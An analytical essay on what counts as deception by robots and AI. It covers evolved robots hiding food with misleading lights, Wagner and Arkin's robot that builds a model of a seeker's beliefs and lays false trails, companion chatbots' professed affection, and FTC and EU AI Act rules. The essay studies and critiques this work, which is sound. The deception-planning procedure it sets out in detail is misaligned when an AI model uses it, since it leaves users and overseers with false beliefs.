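Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition of deception does not depend on who benefits or is harmed. A trait is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone, or of keeping a piece of information from them, and actually does so. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. In human deception, the speaker's intention can supply the function, so the definition covers both a liar and an insect that looks like a twig.

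They drop the benefit condition because people tell lies that help the listener and harm the speaker, and they think evolution could produce something similar. They imagine a group in which some animals become able to detect a predator that the rest cannot, and warn the others with the alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that is not ideal but is better than staying put, and the caller becomes easier to catch. The call could still evolve if it saved enough of the caller's relatives. Fallis and Lewis would reply that the call benefits the caller's genes, which they count as a benefit to the sender, so the two sides differ less than they appear to.

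Artiga and Paternotte's most useful example for the robots is a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. McWhirter would call this deception if the payoffs fit. Artiga and Paternotte call it a collective error, because the misleading effect played no part in producing the behaviour. On their account, a robot from a line with a long history of selection and a robot with a lucky new mutation could behave identically, yet only the first would be a deceiver. This is odd if the aim is to protect the other robots, but it follows from distinguishing deception from accident.

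Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, raises a different worry, which is that tests based on misleading signals and benefit also pick out fair arrangements. Martínez treats sender and receiver as joint designers of a channel that turns states into actions, and asks how well the whole channel serves each of them. The example is Skyrms's game with three types of female, in which terrestrial and amphibious females want to go to the beach and males would rather take them to land or water. These are the average payoffs from three possible arrangements:

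| Arrangement | Average for females | Average for males |
|---|---|---|
| Best for females: both types always go to the beach | 10 | 8.67 |
| Compromise | 7.33 | 9.33 |
| Best for males: each type goes where males prefer | 4.67 | 10 |

In the compromise, exactly halfway between the other two arrangements, terrestrial females go to the beach 70% of the time and amphibious females 30% of the time. A separate signal for each place can achieve this. When an amphibious female sends the signal for the beach, the probability the male assigns to her true type falls from 33% to 30%, and the probability he assigns to her being terrestrial rises to 70%. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's test she deceives him, even though the arrangement is a compromise between their interests. The signal would still count as deceptive if the test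 used reinforcement instead of the full-knowledge baseline, because it gives her 10 and her average payoff is 4.4.

Martínez accepts that a misleading signal that benefits its sender captures an important part of what people mean by deception, and objects mainly to calling it manipulation. If females manipulate males in the arrangement that suits females best, then males also manipulate females, by refusing to go to the beach, in the arrangement that suits males best. A forum post, *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, accepts the symmetry but still distinguishes signals designed to help others decide well from signals designed to control their decisions. Its example is a health agency that advises the public against wearing masks to save masks for doctors. The agency may have good reasons, but anyone who takes the advice as information about how to avoid infection ends up with a worse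 belief.

A robot designer could face the same choice. If a colony has ten robots and room for only eight at the food, it might do best if a light sent two robots to look elsewhere. The light would mislead those two and benefit the others, even though the designer built the system for the good of all.

### Deception without a plan

The false-communication definition covers a light far from the food if the light is false and tends to benefit the robot that shows it. Whether the light is false depends on what blue light means in that line. The robots' response to blue light is a better guide to its meaning than Skyrms and Barrett's method of looking to situations of shared interest, which does not settle the question because these robots competed throughout, and even among clones blue light marked the food in some lines and the poison in others. In the 17 lines where the robots approached blue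 light, a light far from the food misled them, but in the other three it is hard to say that it did. The benefit to the robot showing the light is plausible but less certain, for the reasons given above. A light that is off is harder still to call a false communication, unless darkness counts as a signal.

Under the belief-manipulation definition, none of the robots' behaviour is deception. Their networks had fixed connections and did not compare actions by their effect on other robots' expectations. Selection favoured some behaviours over others, but it is not a player in the game and has no beliefs or aims. It is also unclear whether the receivers made an error. In the 2009 experiment, blue light still indicated the location of food more often than chance, so approaching it was reasonable.

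The experimenters did not intend deception either. They rewarded time at the food, and the robots evolved to conceal it because they were competing for it. A developer who trains agents on a reward that sets them against one another could get the same result without intending it, and would find no plan to deceive by inspecting the agents. Changing what the training rewards can change the signals. According to the review *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a swarm meets its designer's objective better when each robot's interest agrees more closely with the group's. In the 2007 experiments, rewarding whole colonies led even unrelated robots to evolve useful signals. It also made selection less efficient. Among the robots without lights, unrelated robots under colony selection had the lowest scores.

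An evaluator who saw only the robots of generation 500 would find that they emitted light away from the food and were weakly attracted to light, but could not tell whether they had evolved to signal there because it misled other robots. Floreano, Mitri and Keller could say more because they also evolved lines without lights and lines with random lights for comparison, and measured signals and responses in every generation. An evaluator of a trained agent could do something equivalent by saving earlier versions, checking whether the misleading output raised the agent's reward during training, and training another copy that cannot produce that output.

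## A hiding robot programmed to leave a false trail

The reason Wagner and Arkin's robot leaves a false trail is in its program, so we don't have to reconstruct generations of selection to find it. Their running example is a military base under attack. Attackers who find the robot will gain valuable information and hardware, so it must hide and get them to search in the wrong place. Wagner and Arkin chose the false-communication definition for its breadth, then turned it into a test for when a robot should deceive and a procedure for how.

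### When the program deceives

Wagner and Arkin derive one condition from each half of the definition. A false message can benefit the robot only if the robot's payoff depends on what the other party does, so a robot that loses nothing by being found has no reason to lay a false trail. The message needs to be false only if the two parties' interests conflict, since otherwise a true message would serve them both.

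Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, had already written a program that measures both conditions. They took the formulas from interdependence theory, in which the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut classify social situations by who controls whose rewards. The program starts from a table of payoffs for a robot $R$ and another party $H$ with two actions each. Let $o$ be the average change in a party's payoff when that party switches its own action, $p$ the change when the other party switches, and $j$ the part that depends on the combination. Then

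$$\text{dependence of } R = \frac{p_R^2 + j_R^2}{o_R^2 + p_R^2 + j_R^2}$$

$$\text{correspondence} = \frac{2\,(o_R\,p_H + p_R\,o_H + j_R\,j_H)}{o_R^2 + p_R^2 + j_R^2 + o_H^2 + p_H^2 + j_H^2}$$

Dependence measures how much the other party's choice affects the robot, from 0 (not at all) to 1. Correspondence measures how well their interests align, from −1 (opposed) to 1 (shared). A situation "warrants" deception if dependence is above one threshold and correspondence is below another. Hide-and-seek with two hiding places has a dependence of 1, because neither place is better in itself, and a correspondence of −1, because whatever one side wins the other loses.

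Wagner and Arkin tried the test on five standard games. In one manuscript of the paper, Wagner and Arkin require dependence above 0.66 and correspondence below −0.33. Those thresholds do not produce all the verdicts they print:

| Game | Dependence | Correspondence | Printed verdict | Verdict with 0.66 | Verdict with 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
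| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No | No | No |

In the competitive game, the payoffs always add up to 12, and each player's choice changes both payoffs by 6. Dependence is therefore 36/(36 + 36), or 0.5, which is below the test's threshold of 0.66. In a corrected manuscript, Wagner and Arkin lower the threshold to 0.49, and the competitive game passes. The new text wrongly describes the cooperative game's 0.5 as below 0.49, but the error doesn't change the result because that game fails the correspondence test.

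Chicken, in which each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one, has the same scores as the trust game, so it should fail too. Wagner and Arkin call it a borderline case because the result depends on the payoff for the risky action. Under the formulas, if the payoff for taking the risk against a cautious opponent rises from 12 to 20 and the cautious opponent's payoff falls from 4 to 1, correspondence drops to −0.42 and the game passes.

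More seriously, games can pass the test even when it is hard to see how deception would help. In the prisoner's dilemma and the competitive game, one action gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so a false message about what the robot will do gives a well-informed opponent no reason to change actions. The robot would have to mislead the opponent about the opponent's own payoffs. Wagner and Arkin allow for this by calling their conditions necessary but not sufficient, since the robot also needs a false signal that will change the other party's action. The test also leaves out what the robot would lose if the other party caught it and whether deceiving would be right, so "warrants" here means only that deception might benefit the robot.

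Bond and Robinson's definition doesn't strictly imply conflict either. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner describes a later game in which a robot looked at a playing card, a person guessed its colour, and the robot announced whether the guess was right. In the cooperative version, both earned 10 points if the person believed the guess was right. The robot lied after every wrong guess, and both gained. These lies were false communications that benefited the communicator, so they meet the definition. Wagner reserves the term "deceptive lie" for lies that leave the listener worse off, which Bond and Robinson's definition doesn't require.

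### A thousand random situations

Wagner and Arkin generated 1,000 random payoff tables to find out how much a robot might gain from the test. Both conditions held in 19.1% of the tables. Agents that deceived in those situations earned significantly more than agents that never deceived, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time.

The 19.1% figure comes from tables of random numbers, and real robots may meet such situations much more or less often. Both manuscripts report the same figure, although more tables should pass the lower threshold. For normally distributed payoffs, the formulas give about 17% with a threshold of 0.66 and 21% with 0.49, so the figure doesn't show which threshold the simulation used.

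In the simulation, the software gave the other agent a false payoff table, and that agent chose the best action according to it. The deceiver itself sent no signal. Its extra earnings therefore estimate only how much an agent would gain by controlling another's beliefs, and Wagner and Arkin acknowledge that the simulation assumes the ability to deceive.

### The payoffs the seeker should believe in

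The second procedure is meant to supply that ability. Suppose the robot can hide in a left, centre or right corridor, and the seeker has time to search only one. Finding the robot is worth 10 to the seeker and −10 to the robot, and missing it is worth the reverse. Once the robot has picked the left corridor, it knows that the seeker would get 10 for searching there and −10 for searching anywhere else. Wagner and Arkin call these payoffs the true matrix. The seeker doesn't know them, so if the robot leaves muddy tracks to the centre corridor, the seeker may act as if the centre were worth 10 and the left −10. These false payoffs form the induced matrix.

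To construct the induced matrix, the one the seeker is meant to have, the program finds the seeker's action that is worst for the robot, here searching on the left. It subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for that action and adds a constant to the payoffs for the other actions. With both constants at 20, the value Wagner and Arkin used in their experiments, the payoff for the left corridor falls from 10 to −10 and the payoffs for the other two rise from −10 to 10. If both constants were 10, every corridor would be worth 0, and the seeker would have no reason to avoid the left one.

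Next, the program predicts how each false signal available to the robot would change the seeker's view of the payoffs. It selects the signal whose predicted result is closest to the target. Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness cell by cell, but this gave equal weight to differences that would not affect where the seeker searched, so they switched to comparing the average payoff of each of the seeker's actions. The robot then produces the selected signal and hides, and the seeker chooses a corridor.

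### Predicting the seeker's belief

The prediction comes from a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts influence which others and with what probabilities. In this network, the robot's location influences three things a seeker might notice: a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks. Each can point to any of the three corridors. The program works backwards from the evidence to the location.

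In Wagner and Arkin's example, all three signals point to the right corridor. The network gives a probability of 0.9310 for the right corridor and 0.0345 for each of the others. These are the numbers that Bayes' rule produces if the corridors start out equally likely and each signal is three times as likely to appear in the robot's actual corridor as in either of the others. Three such signals multiply the odds by 27:

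$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{heat, sound, tracks on the right}) = \frac{27}{27 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.931$$

One signal alone would give 60%, and two would give 82%. The program multiplies the seeker's payoffs by these probabilities. Added up for each corridor, the results are the payoffs the seeker should expect:

| Corridor searched | True payoff if the robot is on the left | Payoff the program wants the seeker to expect | Expected payoff after three signals on the right |
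|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | −10 | −9.31 |
| Centre | −10 | 10 | −9.31 |
| Right | −10 | 10 | 8.62 |

The match is imperfect because signals on the right cannot also make the centre look attractive, but it is good enough because the seeker only has to prefer one wrong corridor.

Wagner and Arkin describe the network's central variable in one place as the robot's location and in another as the corridor the seeker will search. These are the same only if the seeker believes the signals and acts on them. Wagner and Arkin point out that real deception can lead to an endless regress, in which the deceiver knows the tracks are fake, the target knows that the deceiver knows, and so on. Their network models a seeker who has never considered that somebody might fake the tracks, so it leaves out this regress.

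### What 78% and 95% measure

Wagner and Arkin tested the procedure in a simulated building with three corridors. They created eight types of seeker, one for every combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including a type with no sensors. The hider could fake heat, sound or tracks. Before hiding, it could ask the seeker up to three questions, such as whether it had an infrared sensor, and the seeker always answered truthfully. Wagner and Arkin counted a deception as successful if the seeker searched the wrong corridor.

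The hiding robot's success rate rose from 78% with no questions to 95% with three. The reported margins of error, 5 and 3 points, are too small for the thirty runs per condition that the paper mentions. They would fit about 240 runs per condition, or thirty for each type of seeker. Either way, the robot succeeded more often when it knew more, which was what Wagner and Arkin had set out to show.

The percentages are harder to interpret, because a seeker that picks a corridor at random misses the hider two times in three. The seekers with no sensors missed it in about 66% of runs, and under the paper's scoring each of those misses counts as a successful deception. But these seekers received no signal, so their misses do not meet the third step of Wagner and Arkin's own five-step account of deception.

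The effect of chance can be removed with a little algebra. Suppose a share $f$ of seekers follow the false signal to the wrong corridor and the rest search at random. The success rate $s$ is then

$$s = f + \tfrac{2}{3}(1-f), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = 3s - 2$$

A success rate of 78% means that the signal controlled about 34% of the searches, and a rate of 95% means that it controlled about 85%. Counting every miss as a deception therefore exaggerates how often the hider deceived anyone. It also understates the value of knowing the seeker, because the success rate rose by only 17 percentage points while the share of searches that the signal controlled more than doubled.

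The design almost guarantees this result. A hider that knows the seeker's sensors can always choose a signal that the seeker will detect, unless the seeker has no sensors. If the seven types with sensors always follow the signal and the eighth searches at random, the expected success rate is 7/8 + 1/8 × 2/3, or 95.8%, almost exactly the reported figure. From its questions, the hider learned which signals the seeker would detect, but not how the seeker would interpret them or whether it might be suspicious. Wagner and Arkin concede that the link between knowledge and success may look trivial, but they value it as a connection between deception and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe.

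They also acknowledged that deception is hard to score. A high rate of deception, they write, may show only that the target was weak, and for the same reason they did not compare their program with a rival one. They could still have run the same seekers with no false trail, or with one that pointed to a random corridor, to measure how many misses the signal caused.

### Knocking over markers

The robot trials used Rovios, small wheeled robots with webcams. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot driving to a hiding place usually knocked some over. Before the trials, the hider and the seeker separately drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. To deceive, the hider drove as if to one place, knocked over the markers that went with it, and then turned away to hide somewhere else.

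The hider knocked over only the red marker on all ten of its practice runs to the centre. Knocking over that marker alone is therefore a good false signal for a robot that plans to hide on the left or right. Wagner and Arkin put the resulting probability of "centre" at 94%. The seeker's practice records give that figure if the three places start out equally likely, whereas the hider's own records give 85%. The two robots had learned somewhat different meanings for the markers, because the seeker knocked over the red one on only half of its runs to the centre. The trick works as long as both sets of records make the same place most likely.

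The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials. Georgia Tech's announcement, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, reported that the hiders deceived the seekers "in 75 percent of the trials" but did not mention chance. A seeker choosing at random would miss about 13 times in 20 on average, and would miss 15 or more times about 30% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the hiders deceived the seekers.

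The details of the trials are much better evidence. In 13 of them the hider knocked over the markers it meant to, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker searching at random would miss 13 times in a row only about once in 200 tries. In the other seven trials the hider left the wrong pattern, and the seeker found the hider five times. Twice the hider tried to hit the red marker and missed all the markers. With nothing knocked over, the seeker's records pointed to the right-hand place. Three times the hider accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away its real position.

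The seeker never found the hider in the 13 trials with a correct false trail, while a random seeker would have found it about four times. In the seven trials where driving errors spoiled the trail, the seeker found the hider five times, compared with about two for a random seeker. The overall success rate combines these results, but a builder would want to know both, because preventing the driving errors would take better steering rather than a better model of the seeker.

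### A model of belief inside the broader definition

A seeker that ignores the trail and searches at random finds the hider a third of the time, whatever the hider does. If a hider escapes more than two thirds of the time over many rounds, the seeker must be misreading the signals, because it would do better by ignoring them. The excess over two thirds measures the kind of mistake that Ettinger and Jehiel's definition requires, although Wagner and Arkin were not using that definition.

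The seeker's mistake in the robot trials was to interpret fallen markers as it had learned to from drives on which no robot was trying to mislead anyone. If it had known that the hider always tried to lay a false trail, it could have ruled out the place the markers pointed to and searched one of the other two. It would then have found the hider half the time when the hider left the pattern it intended.

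The robot's program does almost exactly what Ettinger and Jehiel's definition describes, although Wagner later wrote that the definition seemed to have "little applicability" beyond their own research. The robot represents what the seeker will believe after each signal, compares this with the false belief it is programmed to produce, picks the signal that comes closest, and hides where the seeker will not look. Bond and Robinson's definition requires none of these steps. A robot that followed a fixed rule, such as "first knock over the markers for a place you won't use", or that had found the trick by trial and error, would leave much the same trails in the laboratory.

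Wagner and Arkin answer that a deceiver always needs knowledge of its target, though not necessarily explicit knowledge. They argue that camouflage depends on the predator having certain senses, since colouring that fools an animal with colour vision will not hide anything from an infrared sensor. Camouflage does depend on the predator's senses, but calling this "knowledge" stretches the word. A grasshopper's colour suits its predators' eyes because birds ate grasshoppers of other colours. Nothing in the grasshopper represents a bird, whereas the robot's program contains a table of the seeker's payoffs and a network for predicting what the seeker will conclude.

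IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels*, an article on Arkin's later work, reaches the same conclusion as Wagner and Arkin: to fool others, a robot must be able to imagine how they will interpret its actions. The robots that evolved misleading lights are a counterexample, because their networks could not represent another robot's expectations. A model of the target is one way to produce deception, and probably a quick way for a robot that gets a single chance, but the false-communication definition does not require such a model.

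Wagner's card game comes closer to implementing only the definition of deception as a false signal that benefits the sender. Wagner says the robot had no explicit model of lying. It chose the announcement with the highest payoff, and in the competitive version a self-interested robot lied after every correct guess and never after a wrong one. But the payoffs assumed that people would believe whatever it said. When Wagner changed the rules so that people could challenge an announcement, a model of the other party became useful because the robot needed to predict who would challenge it. People in orange prisoner's uniforms did so 80% of the time and people in green doctor's uniforms 20% of the time, and Wagner had the robot learn to tell them apart by their clothes.

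### One verdict, two sets of instructions

Both definitions count the successful false trail as deception. Under the false-communication definition, the trail is false because fallen markers normally show where a robot went, and such trails tend to keep the robot from being found. Under the belief-manipulation definition, the program chooses the trail for its effect on the seeker's belief, the seeker draws the wrong conclusion, and the robot takes advantage of that mistake. The three trails that accidentally gave away the hider's position were not deception under either definition. A false trail laid for a seeker with no sensors is at most attempted deception.

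Without the belief model, a robot that follows a fixed rule for knocking over markers still meets Bond and Robinson's definition, but whether it meets Ettinger and Jehiel's depends on whether somebody chose the rule to exploit seekers' mistakes. If a programmer did, the programmer may be the deceiver, using the robot as a tool.

Under Bond and Robinson's definition, a builder would ask, before adding any deceptive behaviour, whether false signals would on average leave the robot better off than no signal. Wagner and Arkin's two conditions are a rough first filter, but trials without a signal are the real test. Under Ettinger and Jehiel's definition, the builder would also ask which signals the seeker can detect, what those signals have meant in its experience, and whether it has reason to suspect a trick. Wagner and Arkin's hider could take into account only which signals the seeker could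 detect. If the seeker learned from one round to the next, its experience and any reason for suspicion would soon determine whether the false trail worked.

An inspector can read the induced matrix in this robot's program and see what false belief the robot is meant to cause before it has deceived anyone. The evolved robots provided no such evidence. A ban on code containing such a matrix would stop this robot but not one that learned by trial and error which markers to knock over. To catch that robot, the inspector would have to compare the trails it leaves with the places where it hides.

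## Care and companion machines that seem to have feelings

Wagner and Arkin's program contained a description of the belief they wanted the seeker to have. The makers of Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to comfort older people, wanted it to remind people of a pet. They had no particular belief in mind for users to hold, and did not set out to pass Paro off as a real seal. Some users still get the impression that it has thoughts or feelings. Even an object that does nothing can have this effect. Carers sometimes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, some of whom try to feed the doll or give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

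### Judged from the side of the deceived

Sharkey and Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robots, use the dolls to argue that deception needs no intention. They hold that anyone who believes one of today's robots understands or loves them has been deceived, whatever its makers intended. They cite Bond and Robinson's definition in support, but their own criterion drops the half that requires somebody to benefit. It counts any false belief that comes from the robot's appearance or behaviour, which is close to the dictionary definition.

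They treat whether such deception is wrong as a separate question, and answer it by looking at harm. Relatives may visit less often because a robot seems to be keeping someone company. A user may confide in a robot "friend" without knowing that its maker can use what they say to sell things. The philosophers Sorell and Draper object that deception requires intentionally creating a false belief, and that Paro can comfort people without their believing anything false. That is a good defence of Paro for users who know what it is, but not for those who don't.

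The editorial *Sociology of emotion and affect* describes a study by Persson and colleagues of pet robots in five Swedish homes for people with dementia. Ethical guidelines require staff to introduce the robots as robots, but the staff watched how residents reacted and let them decide what the animal was. Some residents thought it was real, some thought it was fake, and some left the question open, much as children do with a stuffed toy. A few became angry because they felt staff had manipulated them into playing with a fake animal.

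But if a false belief is enough for deception, nearly all robots deceive. In *Are social robots inherently deceptive?*, Ciardo, Bolis and colleagues (2026) studied how people explain the behaviour of a robot that was neither humanlike nor built for company. People readily attributed mental states to it, including false beliefs, although nobody had told them a misleading story about it. The result is provisional, but it suggests that Sharkey and Sharkey's criterion would cover many machines whose makers did nothing to encourage this mistake.

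### Whose purpose the signal serves

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, defines deception more narrowly by requiring that it serve a purpose. On this definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people usually attach to that signal, and this serves "some ulterior end" of the robot or a third party. Danaher calls the question of whose end it serves the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man to send. With a companion program, the third party is usually a company.

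Danaher then sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, such as a false medical diagnosis.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- Hidden state deception conceals one that it has. For example, a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps filming.

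Danaher argues that the second type usually isn't deception. Nobody can look inside a partner's mind, so behaviour is the best evidence of what the partner feels. He concludes that if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for you, you are justified in treating the care as genuine, at least for ethical purposes. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, because the rest of its behaviour would not be consistent with sight. A robot that professes affection and then acts against your interests is a false friend because its behaviour is inconsistent, not because it lacks inner feeling.

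The argument's weak point is its comparison with people. Affectionate behaviour is good evidence of affection in humans because the two usually occur together. But when a company has adjusted a program until it sounds affectionate, the program would behave that way whether or not it felt anything. Checking more of its behaviour doesn't help if the company has adjusted all of it. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* also points out that Danaher avoids any metaphysical claim about robots' inner states. His argument could then show at most that a user's belief is justified, not that it is true.

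Danaher judges hidden state deception much more harshly. Someone who shares a history with a companion robot can come to rely on it as a friend, and a friend owes loyalty. If the robot secretly reports to its manufacturer, it betrays the user, which Danaher considers worse than ordinary digital spying. Sætra, who writes about the ethics of social robots, replies that the two types are hard to separate because people infer hidden states from superficial ones, according to Esposito, Rossi and Rossi's review, *Deception in HRI and its Implications*. A user who thinks the robot is fond of them will also expect it to keep their secrets.

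### A robot that applauds wrong answers

Some deception is meant to help its target. A German nursing home put a fake bus stop outside so that residents with Alzheimer's disease who set off for home would wait there safely. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin adopted Bond and Robinson's definition but noted that people sometimes deceive for the benefit of the deceived, as when doctors give placebos. In *Other-oriented Robot Deception* (2016), they called this other-oriented deception and argued that social robots should use only this kind.

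They tested the idea on 34 people aged 58 to 95. Each participant sorted pills into a weekly organizer while a recording read out letters and, at ten unpredictable moments, asked for the third-to-last letter. A small humanoid robot made a happy gesture after a right answer and a sad one after a wrong answer. For half the participants, once they had made more than two mistakes, the robot also made the happy gesture after wrong answers, about twice per person.

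The false praise didn't improve performance. The deceived group got 5.33 questions right on average, and the other group 6.6. Shim and Arkin report no significant difference (p = 0.5), but the usual test gives a significant difference when applied to the averages and spreads they print, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. The deceived participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort. Shim and Arkin take this as a sign of engagement, but it could equally mean that people who thought they were doing well stopped trying so hard, which is not obviously a benefit in rehabilitation.

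Participants also did the task with a screen that turned green or red instead of the robot. They rated the robot's feedback as more "conscious" than the screen's (4.08 out of 5, compared with 2.94), and one described "a sense of wanting to please the robot". The gestures therefore suggested feelings even when the feedback was true. By Danaher's classification, every participant received a superficial signal of emotion, and half also received a false signal about their answers.

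Participants were close to undecided on the general question of whether a robot must always be honest. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, they gave an average of 3.24 to the statement that a robot may hide or misrepresent information to help people, and 3.0 to the statement that a robot should always be honest.

### What people believe, and what they feel

People have firmer views about particular cases. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, respondents read a story about each of Danaher's three types of deception. One robot told an elderly woman that her dead husband was alive, another secretly recorded the people whose house it cleaned, and a third expressed pain. According to an account from the Australian university QUT, respondents recognized all three as deceptive but on average approved only of the first. Some 58% thought such a lie was justified if it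 spares someone's feelings or prevents harm. Respondents did not share Danaher's view that a display of feeling is usually not deceptive, but they were judging a story about somebody else, and Danaher's argument is about what people ought to think.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, a 2025 experiment, compared a robot that handed over an object normally with one that teased the person first, like ice cream sellers who snatch the cone away. People found the teasing robot much more deceptive (effect size 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) and much more enjoyable (0.45), but also less reliable (0.50), less transparent (0.36) and less benevolent (0.27). Enjoyment is therefore poor evidence that a deception did no harm, even when the trick is obvious.

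It is difficult to say whether users of companion programs hold a false belief at all. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports a 2026 experiment in which 52 people chatted with a friendly AI for five consecutive days and, for comparison, kept a journal. They rated chatbots as better at understanding their emotions after the chats than after journaling (67.8 against 51.6 for empathy), but their trust in chatbots was almost the same (3.30 and 3.25).

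People's attachment to a chatbot can also grow faster than their belief that it is a person. *Digital Companionship* (2025) surveyed about 200 users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion program. Replika users saw their chatbot as more of a person than ChatGPT users did, by 0.62 standard deviations, and the gap in love for the chatbot was 1.31 standard deviations. The users had chosen their programs, so the survey cannot show that Replika caused either difference. But the results fit what Sætra calls partial deception in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, where people know they are dealing with a machine and still respond as if it had feelings. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one user of a stress-relief chatbot said it was clearly a bot "but it still felt like it was trying to be understanding".

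Vulnerable users may be at greater risk, but they are not always more credulous. A 2025 review, *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, describes a study in which 29% of people with dementia doubted that a robot could express emotions or understand others, compared with 14% of caregivers. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that long contact with a robot may lead children to believe they are forming a relationship that the robot is incapable of.

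### Who communicates, and who gains?

Suppose a companion program greets returning users with "I missed you". Bond and Robinson's definition hardly applies if the program is the communicator, because it is unclear what the program could gain. If the company is the communicator, it gains when lonely users keep paying. Esposito and colleagues favour the second reading, holding that a robot can only be an instrument of deception and that its developers are responsible. Sharkey and Sharkey likewise hold programmers responsible for the misleading signals of Arkin's robots, and extend this to the evolved robots, since people designed the conditions in which those robots evolved.

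Sometimes the company is clearly the communicator. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) quotes Replika's website, which advertises "The AI companion who cares". It is harder to identify the communicator behind the greeting, because nobody has to have written it to mislead. A company might try a hundred greetings and keep the one after which the most users renewed. That greeting would survive because it benefits the company, much as the firefly's flash survives because it brings in prey.

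Strictly applied, the false-communication definition excludes signals that benefit only the receiver, such as false praise that helps a patient and earns the sender nothing. Shim and Arkin's category therefore does not fit the definition they had adopted. A patient's improvement could count as a benefit to the therapist, but if every goal the sender cares about counts, the requirement that the sender benefit excludes very little. In practice, the deceived are seldom the only ones to gain. For example, Shim and Arkin motivated participants by telling them all that their pay would depend on performance, then gave them more money by paying everyone the maximum.

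The belief-manipulation definition, like Sobel's test, handles benevolent deception more easily than the sender-benefit definition does. In game theory, a player's payoff can include someone else's welfare. A therapist may choose false feedback because the patient will draw the wrong conclusion from it and work harder. If the therapist's payoff includes the patient's welfare, the therapist is taking advantage of the patient's error.

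The belief-manipulation definition does not count users as deceived if they know the program feels nothing and grow fond of it anyway, because they make no erroneous inference. If Danaher is right that users are justified in trusting consistent displays of affection, the definition also excludes many users who do not know the program feels nothing.

### Intention and effect in law

Consumer law in the United States defines deception by its likely effect on consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a test with three elements in its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception. A representation, omission or practice must be "likely to mislead the consumer", which the FTC judges from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decisions about a product. The FTC restated the same test in 2016.

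None of the three elements refers to the company's intention or profit. A practice can also be deceptive before it has fooled anyone, since the Federal Reserve's summary of the standard covers a practice that "misleads or is likely to mislead". The FTC partly settles Sobel's question of how credulous a "reasonable" receiver may be by judging a practice aimed at a particular group from that group's perspective. A robot pet advertisement aimed at people with dementia would have to be clear to them.

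The European Union's AI Act combines intention and effect. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the next condition: "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

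"Purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intention, but "or the effect" suggests that it doesn't. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the provision and its official guidelines, concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. One way to reconcile the two phrases is to require that a developer chose the technique on purpose, but not that they intended the distortion it causes.

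The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as non-binding in *Prohibited practices*. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

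The harm condition makes the European ban much narrower than the American test. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) describes a cleaning robot that gets people to move by saying, "I'm just a poor cleaner who has to do its job." The designers meant the line to influence behaviour, but stepping aside for a robot harms nobody, so Article 5(1)(a) would not prohibit it. The article could prohibit a companion machine whose declarations of love led an ill user to abandon treatment.

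### Verdicts, and what a developer would have to test

| Case | Belief-manipulation definition | False-communication definition |
|---|---|---|
| A company writes "I missed you" so that users will believe it and keep paying, and they do | Deception | Deception |
| A company keeps the greeting because it raises renewals, without considering what users believe | Not deception | Deception, with the company as communicator |
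| A therapist has a robot praise wrong answers solely to help a patient, who believes it | Deception, if the patient's welfare counts in the therapist's payoff | Not deception, unless helping counts as a benefit to the therapist |
| A user knows that the program feels nothing but becomes attached | Not deception | Deception if the display is false and tends to benefit the company |

In the first two rows, "I missed you" is false only if the program has no such feeling. Danaher holds that this lack of feeling would have to show in the rest of the program's behaviour.

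Under an effect-based test, a developer could not defend the second case by saying that nobody meant to mislead. The developer would have to find out what users believe. Asking users of the finished product would not show whether its affectionate language caused their beliefs, because people attribute mental states even to plain robots. A better study would give some users the affectionate version and others a version that does the same job in neutral language, then compare what they believe about the machine's feelings, how much they confide in it and what they spend. The participants should resemble the real users, including any with dementia.

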